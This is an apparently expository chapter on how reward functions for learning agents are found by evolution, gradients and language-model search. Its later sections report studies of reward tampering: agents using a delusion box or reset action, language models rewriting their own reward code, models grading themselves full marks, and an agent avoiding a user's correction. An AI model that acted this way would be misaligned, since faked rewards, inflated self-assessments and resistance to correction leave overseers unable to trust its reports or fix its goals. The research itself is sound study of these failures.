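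In a task where a taxi had to pick up and deliver a passenger, no single reward function on the researchers' list helped much. The agent did well when the critic-agent learned to switch between rewards depending on the situation, for example by rewarding the taxi first for reaching the passenger. This worked only when the planner already had a correct model of the town. When the planner had to learn the model, its behaviour kept changing, which may have misled the critic-agent.

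The budget in these experiments covers processor time but not the researchers' own work. The researchers chose what the rewards could depend on, including the distance to food in the first test, and a poor choice could have left the critic-agent with no useful reward to find. But Bratman and colleagues note that even a search that takes a lot of computation can be worthwhile if agents use the reward for long enough. Animals benefit this way because each inherits a reward function that selection shaped over many generations.

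## How reward functions are found: evolution, gradients and written programs

Testing every candidate reward function works only when there are few of them. If a reward function assigns one of ten values to each of four conditions, there are 10,000 possible functions. With twenty conditions there are 10²⁰, and a fair test of each would take many simulated lives. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that find a good reward function after trying a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

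### Creatures that inherited their goals

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman used evolution to search for reward functions. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. A creature died if it ran out of energy or a predator caught it, and it could reproduce once it had stored enough energy. As Mitchell and Forrest (1993) explain in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, each creature had two neural networks. The *action network* chose its next move, and the *evaluation network* scored how good its current situation was. The creature inherited its evaluation network, which stayed fixed for life, and the starting weights of its action network, which it adjusted by learning.

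The learning signal was the change in the creature's evaluation from one step to the next:

r = E(xₜ) − E(xₜ₋₁)

When the evaluation rose, the creature became more likely to repeat its last action in similar circumstances, and when it fell, less likely. For example, a creature whose evaluation went from 0.3 to 0.5 as it came closer to a plant would learn to approach plants, even if it had never eaten one. Creatures with useful evaluations tended to live longer and pass them on, with occasional mutations.

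Singh and colleagues class this as evolving secondary reward, and the formula shows why. An ordinary learner's prediction error is r + γV(s′) − V(s). With no primary reward and γ = 1, only the change in V remains, so the evaluation network acts as a value function. Being near a plant is good because it tends to lead to a meal, just as a feeder's click is good because food follows. But a rat has to learn the click's value, whereas these creatures were born with their evaluations, so one could equally call the signal a primary reward that functions as a secondary one.

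It matters that the creatures learned from *changes* in the evaluation. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, rewarded an agent in a small maze with the correct long-term value of each state. The agent did no better than one given random negative rewards, apparently because it found a loop of valuable states and stayed there instead of going to the goal. An agent rewarded for reaching the goal and for increases in value was among the best.

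### Did inheriting an evaluation help?

Ackley and Littman compared populations by roughly how long they lasted before dying out. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out far sooner. But Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests and few of the settings needed to repeat the experiment.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of population. They also tested creatures whose networks they had replaced with short lists of "if this, do that" rules. These were the average survival times in steps:

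| Population | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither (fixed weights) | 905 | Not tested |

The first three rows are in the same order as in the original experiment, but the neural populations that only evolved did worse than creatures that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. Each trial stopped after 2,000 steps, which may be too short for evolution to achieve much. Ackley and Littman described effects that appeared over more than three million steps.

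Neural populations that evolved as well as learned lasted only about 61 steps longer than those that only learned. This gain can't be credited to the inherited evaluation alone, because the creatures also inherited their starting behaviour. Switching from networks to rules made a bigger difference, because rule-based creatures that only learned outlasted neural ones that also evolved.

The genes in Ackley and Littman's long runs provide better evidence that the inherited evaluation mattered, at least at first. In early generations, the genes that made creatures rate being near food as good stayed much the same across the population, while those for starting behaviour varied. Creatures still had to learn to approach food, and they needed the right evaluation to do so. Later the pattern reversed, because creatures approached food from birth and mutations in the evaluation therefore did less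 harm. Ackley and Littman saw this as a case of the *Baldwin effect*, in which a behaviour that individuals first have to learn gradually becomes inborn.

They also described *shielding*, in which good inborn behaviour protects a bad learning network from selection. An evolved reward function can therefore deteriorate once survival no longer depends on it.

### Evolving the reward as a program

In Ackley and Littman's work, evolution could change the weights of the evaluation network but not its structure. *Genetic programming* evolves whole programs. It starts with random ones, keeps those that score best, and alters and recombines them to produce the next generation.

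In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) evolved programs that served as reward functions in the hungry-thirsty world. Each program took facts about the agent's state and returned a reward. A program's score was the fitness of agents that learned from its rewards in various layouts.

When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best one still beat the function that Singh and colleagues had found by exhaustive search. Niekum's method could use any number, whereas the exhaustive search chose from a fixed set. Letting the programs also use the agent's position improved the result slightly. Food and water were always in corners, so a program could perhaps use position without knowing which corner held food and which held water.

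The extra inputs made the search space much larger, but the search that included position caught up by about the tenth generation. Niekum also added two or four useless inputs, random whole numbers from 0 to 4, and these slowed progress only a little. The method can therefore identify which inputs matter, at least in a small world. A longer article, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* by Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), also considers environments that change over time.

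### Following the gradient

Evolution has to run many agents to find out whether a change in the reward helps, while gradient methods use knowledge of how the agent works to calculate which change would help.

Suppose the can-collecting robot's battery is low, and the robot recharges with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Learning adjusts w, which starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. The robot receives an internal reward of η for recharging and none for searching. On average, one learning step changes w to

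w′ = w + αp(1 − p)η

The company doesn't care about η. It gains 1 if the robot recharges and 0 if it searches. With a learning rate α of 1, a small increase in η has these effects:

1. Raising η by 0.1 raises w′ by 0.025, because p(1 − p) is 0.25.
2. Raising w′ by 0.025 raises the probability of recharging by about 0.006.
3. The company's expected gain therefore also rises by about 0.006.

The effect is positive, so the method increases η. If recharging cost the company money, the effect would be negative and the method would reduce η. With U as the designer's score, the calculation is

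dU/dη = dU/dw′ × dw′/dη

The first factor is how the policy affects the designer's score, which standard methods can estimate from experience. The second is how the reward affects the policy. To calculate it, the designer has to know the agent's learning or planning rule.

A real agent updates its estimates thousands of times, and each update affects the next. Dabney and Barto traced these effects backward from the last step of an agent's life to the first. In the hungry-thirsty world, they started with random rewards and, after more than 100 lives, had a reward function almost as good as the one from exhaustive search. The search took minutes, much less time than exhaustive or genetic search. The method had no gradient to follow when an agent went its whole life without eating, so in those cases they changed the rewards partly at random.

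### Improving the reward during one life

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) introduced a method for adjusting the reward function during the agent's only lifetime. The agent plans a few steps ahead and usually takes the action that looks best. Its reward is a weighted sum of features, such as eating a worm or visiting a place after a long absence. Raising a feature's weight by 1 raises the value of a plan by the discounted number of times the feature occurs in it, which gives the second factor in the equation. When the designer's reward arrives, the algorithm shifts the weights to make the actions that led to it more likely.

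Sorg and colleagues tested this on the bird that can see the worm but can plan only a few steps ahead. Its reward started as the designer's own. Birds that planned six steps ahead gained nothing from changing it, because the worm was never more than six steps away. Birds that planned fewer steps ahead improved considerably.

The choice of features also mattered. With enough experience, a reward with a separate number for every combination of observation and action led to the best possible behaviour at every planning depth. A reward that used only eating, recency and a constant helped birds that planned three to five steps ahead to learn faster, but those that planned fewer steps never reached the best performance.

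A drawback of the larger version is that its reward function can store instructions for acting instead of a goal. It has enough numbers to produce any policy, however wrong the agent's model is. Sorg and colleagues demonstrated this by giving birds a model without the walls between the corridors. The birds took more than ten times as long to learn a good reward, and those that planned furthest ahead were slowest, but all of them eventually behaved as well as possible. A bird that didn't plan at all favoured the action with the highest reward, so its reward function was its policy, and the method became an ordinary way of learning a policy.

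The method also works for teams. In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) let each of two agents learn its own reward, with a shared team reward as the designer's score. In two small worlds, these teams did better than teams whose members both pursued the team reward directly. They did so even when learning the reward used up some of the agents' planning time, the stricter test Bratman and colleagues had proposed. Separate rewards also helped the agents take on different roles.

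### Rewards for agents that learn a policy

Many modern agents learn a policy directly instead of planning. They use *policy gradient* methods, which make actions more likely when they lead to high returns. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards For Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended reward learning to such agents. A neural network supplies an intrinsic reward, which the agent adds to the task's reward when it updates its policy. The method then adjusts the network so that the updated policy would have earned more of the task's reward alone. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, this improved performance on most tasks but not all.

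That agent had to learn a useful reward while learning the task. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), by Zheng, Oh and colleagues, instead learned a reward over many lives. Each life begins with a new task and a randomly initialized policy, so an agent benefits from earlier lives only through the reward function. The method adjusts the reward function after every few policy updates until the life ends. Because a reward's effects may appear much later, a *lifetime value function* estimates how well the rest of the life will go.

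The rewards learned this way encoded exploration strategies. In one world, the value of certain objects varied between lives, and the reward led agents to learn early which were worth collecting. When the values switched partway through each life, the reward discouraged agents from committing fully to their current habits before the switch. This is close to the division of labour that Singh and colleagues expected between selection and learning. The rewards also worked for agents with a different learning algorithm or whose actions had different effects from those in training. An inherited policy is less useful when the controls change, because it specifies actions rather than results.

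Gradients can also help a designer who has only a rough idea of what to reward. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, combine the task's reward with the designer's hint:

r = f + φ₂ × (task reward) + φ₃ × (hint)

The method can adjust the function f and both weights, and the designer's score counts only the task's reward. If the hint misleads the agent, the method can reduce φ₃ to zero. It also favours rewards that work with a low discount factor, meaning they quickly show whether an action was good. A penalty of 1 at every step before the goal gives frequent feedback but doesn't help an agent choose a direction.

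Gupta and colleagues report good results even with misleading hints. The method could have helped the experts in Booth and colleagues' study, most of whom added extra rewards and many of whom made the task worse. But the theory assumes that the agent settles on a stable policy for each reward function the method tries.

### Reward functions written by language models

A language model can write a reward function as ordinary code. The best-known early system was Eureka, from 2023. It gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code, then trained agents on several of the reward programs the model wrote. GPT-4 used statistics from this training to write better programs. Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Researchers were still developing this approach in 2026, in work such as *MLREF*.

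Eureka's tasks had clear measures of success. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) looked for a reward that measures how interesting a mathematical idea is, which is much harder to define. Their environment, FERMAT, contains a growing network of definitions, conjectures and theorems. An agent can extend it with nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and can send a conjecture to an automatic prover. For example, applying the rule "there exists" to "y = x × z" gives "there is a z such that y = x × z", which is the definition of "x divides y".

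Most combinations of these rules lead to dull mathematics. The agent therefore uses an *interestingness measure*, a Python function that scores each new idea in the context of the theory so far. The researchers score the measure by counting how many items from a fixed list the agent rediscovers within a minute. One list has 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from an introductory book on number theory, and another has 67 for a number system with 27 elements.

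The search runs for 64 rounds. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, writes new functions from prompts that include some of the best so far. Four separate populations keep the functions varied. Every eight rounds, the model also picks out useful pieces of code from the best functions and adds them to a library. Tsoukalas and colleagues call this method EvoAbstract. Without the library, it is essentially FunSearch, an earlier method. If each round produces two functions and each function gets 16 one-minute trials, a search needs about 34 hours of computing, although many trials could run at once.

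These are the average numbers of listed items that agents found from three starting points:

| Interestingness measure | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | 27-element system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Best measure written by people | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 attempts | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best attempt | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
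| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The best measure written by people was 1 divided by the number of steps needed to construct an idea. Evolution greatly improved on it in two of the three cases. GPT-4o's unaided attempts were little better than random on average, so most of the benefit came from repeated testing and selection. Both language models are old, and a newer one might write better measures without help.

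The library did not clearly help. EvoAbstract did better than FunSearch from only one starting point, by 1.57 items, and its results there had a standard deviation of 10.5 over four runs. Tsoukalas and colleagues noticed that EvoAbstract often improved faster at first but then got stuck, because the model kept reusing the same pieces of code.

The agents found addition, multiplication, divisibility and a function that counts a number's divisors when they started with only zero, the successor function (which adds 1) and equality. They also found powers and prime numbers when they started with arithmetic. They rarely found the listed conjectures, and by the time they reached prime numbers, the network was too large for them to do much with the idea. Even the best measures could rate equality too highly, which led to many redundant or empty statements.

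The measure is a reward only in a limited sense, because the agent doesn't learn from it. A fixed procedure uses the scores to choose what to do next. The experiment shows that a search can find a useful guide to exploration, but it doesn't test whether an agent could learn to do mathematics from such a reward.

### Cost, readability and transfer

The methods require different things from the designer and produce different kinds of result:

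| Method | What it varies | Main cost | Readability of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving networks | Inherited weights | Many lives over many generations | Poor |
| Genetic programming | Whole programs | Many lives for each generation | Good if the programs stay short |
| Gradient methods | Weights in the reward function | Calculating how reward affects the agent | Good with a few named features, poor with a neural network |
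| Language models | Program text | Testing each program, plus running the model | Usually good |

Gradient methods can save a lot of time, but they tend to find the best reward function near their starting point, which may not be the best overall. Evolution and language models can make larger changes to the reward function and work with agents that the designer can't differentiate through.

Because their programs were readable, Tsoukalas and colleagues could examine the code of one of the best and find variants of measures that people had written earlier, alongside new ones, such as a score for the variety of rules used to construct an idea. But a readable format doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the result. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo chose rule lists partly because people might be able to interpret them, and left the interpretation to future work.

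There is less evidence about whether learned rewards transfer between agents. The rewards that Zheng's team learned over many lives worked with a different learning algorithm, but Booth and colleagues found that changing the discount factor could almost completely reorder the best reward functions. A reward learned for one agent may therefore need retesting before another agent uses it. High scores can also be partly luck, as with the drives found by search that Metoyer tested in November 2026.

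### Who supplies the score

All these methods need a standard for comparing reward functions, and a person has to supply it. Niekum counted the steps an agent spent free of hunger, and Sorg and colleagues counted worms. Ackley and Littman came closest to doing without a score, because their creatures simply lived, reproduced or died. But they still wrote the world's rules, including how much energy food provided and how much a creature needed to reproduce.

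The choice matters especially for mathematical interestingness. Tsoukalas and colleagues searched for measures that lead to a list of textbook ideas, then judged the measures by the same list. A high score therefore shows that a measure recovers mathematics people already consider worth teaching. Finding a measure that leads to interesting new mathematics would require a way to score ideas that aren't on any existing list.

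## When the selected reward departs from what it was selected for

Selection compares reward functions only by how agents with them behave in the environment they live in. Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour there get the same score, even if they would produce different behaviour somewhere else. In a forest where everything sweet contains calories, an animal rewarded for sweetness eats the same food as one rewarded for calories, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. The two animals behave differently only when they are offered something like saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories.

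In the optimal reward problem, r* is the reward that is best on average for an agent A in environments drawn from P. It is not guaranteed to be best for a different agent or in an environment outside P. Sorg's birds that lived 12,000 to 25,000 steps did best with a reward that punished eating fish. A bird that inherited this reward but lived 50,000 steps would still avoid fish, even though it had plenty of time to benefit from them.

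### Sweetness and contraception

Biologists call it *evolutionary mismatch* when a trait that helped an animal's ancestors stops helping in a changed environment. The usual example is the liking for sugar. *The Human Sweet Tooth* explains that sweetness signals both calories and safety, since sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. The liking appears to be inborn, as newborns respond to sweet tastes with pleased expressions and sucking, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*. The same paper reports that only 9% of children and 19% of adults in the UK keep to the recommended limit on free sugars. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* makes the same argument about fat and salt, which were also once hard to get.

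The liking for sweetness can go wrong in several ways. Sweetness accurately signals that sugar contains calories, but many people already get more calories than they need. With artificial sweeteners the signal is wrong because, as *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* points out, they separate sweetness from calories. Sweet things can also be unsafe, such as antifreeze, which often contains ethylene glycol, a sweet poison that causes a large share of fatal accidental poisonings in dogs.

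Mismatch probably does not fully explain unhealthy eating. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* argues that past scarcity is not enough to account for it and considers whether gut microbes also influence what people eat. The homeostatic reward formula also supports this view, since under it food stops being rewarding at the setpoint unless its taste adds a separate reward.

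Contraception separates a reward from its usual consequence even more clearly. On Samuelson and Swinkels' account, evolution made sex rewarding because people didn't know enough about how it led to descendants. People who use contraception do know, but they still find sex rewarding. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this explanation of small families as the "adaptive lag" hypothesis, which holds that natural selection never shaped human psychology to aim at the best family size, because the desire for sex used to be enough to produce children.

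But modern contraception can't have started the decline in births, which *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* dates to the later 19th century in most of Europe, long before the contraceptive pill. Births fell while living standards were rising, whereas animals usually reproduce more when resources are plentiful. The desire for wealth and status may also no longer lead people to have more children. In small-scale societies, richer people have often had more children, but *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes that many studies of market economies find no such link or find that richer people have fewer.

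Researchers also disagree about whether small families reduce fitness. Behavioural ecologists have generally assumed that they do, according to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* discusses another view, that parents may do as well in the long run by having fewer children and investing more in each. Contraception shows that a reward can continue without the result that once made it useful, but it is weaker evidence that modern people are bad at passing on their genes.

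Evolution has no intentions, so people who eat sweets or use contraception are not cheating it. Fitness only measures which genes spread. A designer does have an objective, and can change the reward after noticing that an agent no longer serves that objective. The two cases are alike only in that an outer process selected a reward for its effects, and then the effects changed.

### Testing a selected reward on a new task

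Metoyer tested this kind of change directly in October 2026, in small grid games where an agent handles keys and doors. Metoyer preregistered the study by publishing the predictions and statistical tests before running the search.

Each candidate reward had four needs, which responded to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need had a weight, an amount by which an event relieved it, and a rate at which it grew back, so the search was over twelve numbers. The reward was the fall in the weighted sum of the squared needs, and the agent received it on top of the game's own reward.

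Random search and CMA-ES each tried 120 candidates. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that concentrates on the region where earlier candidates did well. Each candidate trained three agents on each of two games, for 1,440 runs in all, and another 120 runs retested the three best candidates from each method. An agent's score was its average success rate over all of training, so agents that learned sooner scored higher.

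Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with each selected reward, on the two games from the search and on a third that the search had never used. For comparison, other agents had only the game's reward, a novelty bonus, or the hand-designed needs from Metoyer's earlier study:

| Added reward | First search game | Second search game | New game | New game: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
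| Selected by random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

In the three registered comparisons on the new game, the CMA-ES reward beat the random-search reward, the novelty bonus and the game's reward alone, as Metoyer had predicted. But only four runs with the CMA-ES reward solved the game, meaning that the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time by the end of training. All 20 runs with the hand-designed needs solved it. In this game, those needs responded only to picking up a key and opening the locked door, so the designer had told the agent which events mattered.

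Under the CMA-ES reward, the need to open doors never refills, so the agent is rewarded only for the first door it opens in each attempt. Both games in the search have only one door, which is locked. In the new game, the agent has to open an ordinary door to reach the key, and Metoyer suggests that the gap may arise because this uses up the reward before the agent gets to the locked door. If so, the search could not distinguish a reward for opening any door from a reward for opening the locked door, much as natural selection could not distinguish sweetness from calories. Metoyer hasn't tested this explanation, and the hand-designed need for doors also differed in that it refilled.

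The hand-designed needs aren't better in general. In the second search game, where they responded to any pickup and any door, they scored 0.073, far below both selected rewards. The more sophisticated search had no clear benefit either, since the tests showed no difference between the two selected rewards on the games used to select them. Metoyer suspects that only four choices mattered much (positive weights for pickups and doors, and no refilling of either need), and a random candidate gets all four right one time in 16.

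### An action that empties every need

The agents had seven possible actions, one of which normally did nothing. Metoyer changed this action so that it set every need to zero, then retrained 20 agents on the first game with the CMA-ES reward. The search for that reward had never included such an action. The retrained agents had an average learning score of 0.136 and solved 4 of 20 runs, while 20 agents without the changed action averaged 0.829 and solved all 20. Agents with no added reward had scored 0.286 in the earlier runs, so the CMA-ES reward, which had greatly improved learning, apparently hurt it once the changed action was available.

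Meanwhile, the agents' internal reward went up. Agents with the reset action collected 0.637 on average, compared with 0.592 for agents without it. The most an agent can get from the drive in one attempt is the drive's starting level. The four weights add up to about 2.56 and each need starts at 0.5, so that level is 2.56 × 0.5² = 0.64.

Late in training the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for an agent choosing among the seven actions at random, so they weren't pressing it compulsively. Their choices stayed close to random. One press empties all four needs, and three of them never refill, so picking up the key or opening the door afterwards earns no extra reward. An untrained agent presses the button about once in seven steps, so the drive stops rewarding progress almost immediately. That would explain why the drive stopped helping, but not why the agents did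 worse than agents without a drive.

Metoyer's earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving*, shows that the learning was at fault. With its hand-designed needs, an agent that failed to solve the game could earn at most 0.75 in an attempt. On each of 200 layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and solving the game. The trained agents earned about 0.7. Across four versions of the experiment, they solved the game in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset action. A penalty of 0.01 for each use of the reset action barely helped, but in the version where Metoyer raised the penalty to 0.1, all 20 runs succeeded.

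Small grid games are good for disproving general claims. These results show that neither selecting a reward for its usefulness nor limiting how much it can give is enough to prevent shortcuts. The games also take little enough computation to allow 1,900 training runs in a single study, and they are simple enough to calculate what an agent could have earned.

Metoyer's experiments can't show how common such failures are elsewhere. They used one learning algorithm, one new game and one reset action, and random exploration was bound to find that action because it was always one of seven. An animal, by contrast, would have to invent Olds's electrode before it could use it. A more capable learner might also discover that it gets the most reward by both resetting its needs and solving the game. Metoyer recommends including shortcuts in the environments used for selection, but designers can include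 only the shortcuts they have thought of.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies idealized agents that consider every world a computer program could generate, give each a probability, and plan perfectly. No real computer could run these agents, but studying them shows what a goal leads to when the agent isn't limited by its ability to learn or plan.

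Everything such an agent observes first passes through a *delusion box*. The box runs any program the agent writes for it and can replace what comes from the world with something else. Ring and Orseau ask which agents would use it:

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward in its observations | Sets the reward to its maximum of 1 at every step |
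| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Feeds itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | The number of possible worlds it can rule out | Avoids using it consistently |

For the reinforcement learner, the argument is a short calculation. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it expects from the world if it leaves a real box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the full reward in every world without a box. It therefore uses the box at the latest when

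P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is about 67% sure that the box works. The agent can change its reward without changing the rest of its observations, so it still sees the world. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see it.

The knowledge seeker has no use for the box because a sequence it wrote itself can't tell it anything about the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That doesn't follow, because an agent that never deceives itself may still do nothing useful for anyone. The knowledge seeker could also get stuck in front of the noisy television. The theory's possible worlds are deterministic programs, so each random dot on the screen rules out every world that would have shown a different one.

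Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agent's program. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can have the maximum reward forever, as long as its program stays intact. They argue that, in a simplified case with only two possible programs, its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. Such an agent would still need to understand the world, but only to protect itself.

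These agents abandon their tasks for a different reason from Metoyer's. Metoyer's agents could use the reset action to fill their needs but not to fake the game's own reward, so solving the game was still the best policy, though they failed to learn it. With the delusion box, an agent can fake all of its reward, so the best policy under its reward function is to leave the world alone and set its reward to 1.

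### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways for an agent to interfere with its reward. In *reward-function tampering*, the agent changes either the rule that produces the reward or the feedback that trains that rule. They count Olds's rats as an example. In *input tampering*, the rule stays the same but receives false information, as when a self-driving car exploits a GPS fault so that it appears to have arrived. The delusion box is input tampering, and so is Metoyer's reset action, because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input.

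Neither term covers an agent that exploits a badly chosen reward. For example, the simulated cyclist that rode in circles did not tamper with its reward function or its sensors.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds with a grid where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. A user will correct it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and pushing everything into the goal area. In another version, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds over its own camera and then go to the goal area, so that it appears to have delivered diamonds.

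In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that better learning wouldn't prevent this. If people send a large reward when they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the reward being sent. Every reward it has received fits both explanations, so no observation can prove the second one wrong.

The proposed remedies change what the agent maximizes:

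| Remedy | Prevents tampering with | Why tampering stops paying | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge all future events by the present reward function | The function | A new function can't raise the present one's score | The agent may resist correction |
| Treat the intended reward as a fact to learn | The function | The agent can't change the fact, and false evidence doesn't help it | Depends on correct assumptions about the evidence |
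| Base reward on the whole history | The inputs | The history includes the act of taping up the picture | The designer may need to know the right behaviour already |
| Base reward on the agent's beliefs | The inputs | The agent knows that the picture is fake | Needs an accurate model and beliefs that the reward function can interpret |

Whether a user can correct an agent's reward function depends on how the agent plans. Take the case of an agent that is rewarded for collecting rocks when the user wants diamonds. If it takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though it would keep its present reward function, it doesn't try to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Having the agent learn the intended reward also carries a risk, because it might press people for answers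 to get more evidence.

Bill Hibbard proposed basing reward on the agent's beliefs in response to the delusion box. This requires the agent to have an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends the requirement by arguing that an agent without such a model has more basic problems, since somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger with or without a delusion box. This is a fair reply for gross errors, but an agent can model objects well and still represent its task wrongly.

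Everitt and colleagues derive these results from causal diagrams under stated assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if other people can read the reward function and respond to it. The remedies also do not establish whether the reward function was good to begin with. Gershman's requirement that self-chosen goals resist self-deception addresses a related problem for agents that set their own rewards.

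### Stronger agents and self-graded models

A reward can also stop serving its designer because the agent improves. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a designer whose preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent gets an approximation based only on outcomes. A humanoid robot acting at random falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to increase that reward. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed approximation leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, while limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. Sorg and colleagues also found that the right reward depends on the agent's capabilities, since a limited agent may need a different reward from an unlimited one.

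Evidence from language models is mixed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to exploit. After this training, which might never occur in practice, the models rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of trials, although they had never been trained to do so. Further training against such behaviour didn't eliminate it.

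Tampering is much more common when it takes no ingenuity. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two small language models perform a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. If honest work can earn at most 0.2, a model earns at least 0.8 more by always giving itself full marks, however bad its answers are.

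When one model's own grades set its reward for summarizing news articles, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the summaries' overlap with reference summaries, a measure of their quality, stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, the same model's quality score reached about 0.20. When it graded itself but the grade didn't affect the reward, it still overrated its summaries, but by about 0.55 instead of 0.92. The effect was smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong, and the other model inflated its grades in arithmetic while still getting 75% of the answers right. Pursuing internal reward can therefore completely replace doing the task, though it doesn't always. When it does, an observer can't use even a nearly perfect internal reward to judge how well the agent is doing what it was built to do.

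## Whether one number can represent many drives

Metoyer's agents had several needs, and Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals regulated several bodily quantities. In both cases the critic combined these into a single number before the agent learned from it. Some researchers think this step loses something important. Their objections raise three questions: whether a critic can combine many drives into one number, whether every goal can be expressed as one number, and whether brains work this way.

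### Combining drives

The simplest way to represent many drives with one number is a weighted sum. Suppose a step brings an agent 2 units of food, no water and 1 unit of danger. These three numbers form a *vector reward*. With weights of 1 for food, 1 for water and −3 for danger, the single reward is 2 + 0 − 3 = −1. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, anyone who knows how an individual combines the objectives can reduce the vector to one number. The weights describe that individual's preferences.

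One objection is that the weights on different drives change. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region behind the forehead that may represent the value of different things in a common currency. Food has a higher value there when an animal is hungry, and drink when it is thirsty. But a single reward can change in the same way if the agent's state includes hunger and thirst. Hamidi and Deacon, who doubt that one number can represent an animal's goals, accept that a fixed drive function can combine several drives and that the state can account for weights that vary with context.

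Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger can't share a reward signal because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This is less convincing, because the return already depends on when rewards arrive. If a burn gives a reward of -5 at every step until the animal treats it, and hunger gives no negative reward for another hundred steps, the animal gets a higher return by treating the burn first.

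Weighted sums cannot represent some preferences for balance. Suppose an animal can choose between three plans. One yields 10 units of food and no water, another yields 10 units of water and no food, and the third yields 4 units of each. If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the plans score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no choice of weights favours the balanced plan, even though an animal that needs both might do best with it.

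A critic that produces only one number can still rank a balanced plan above a one-sided plan if it combines the drives nonlinearly. In Keramati and Gutkin's Euclidean version, drive is the animal's distance from its setpoints. If the animal starts 10 units short of both food and water, a one-sided plan removes one deficit and leaves the other, for a distance of 10. The balanced plan leaves it 6 units short of each, for a distance of √72, or about 8.5.

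### Five conditions on a goal

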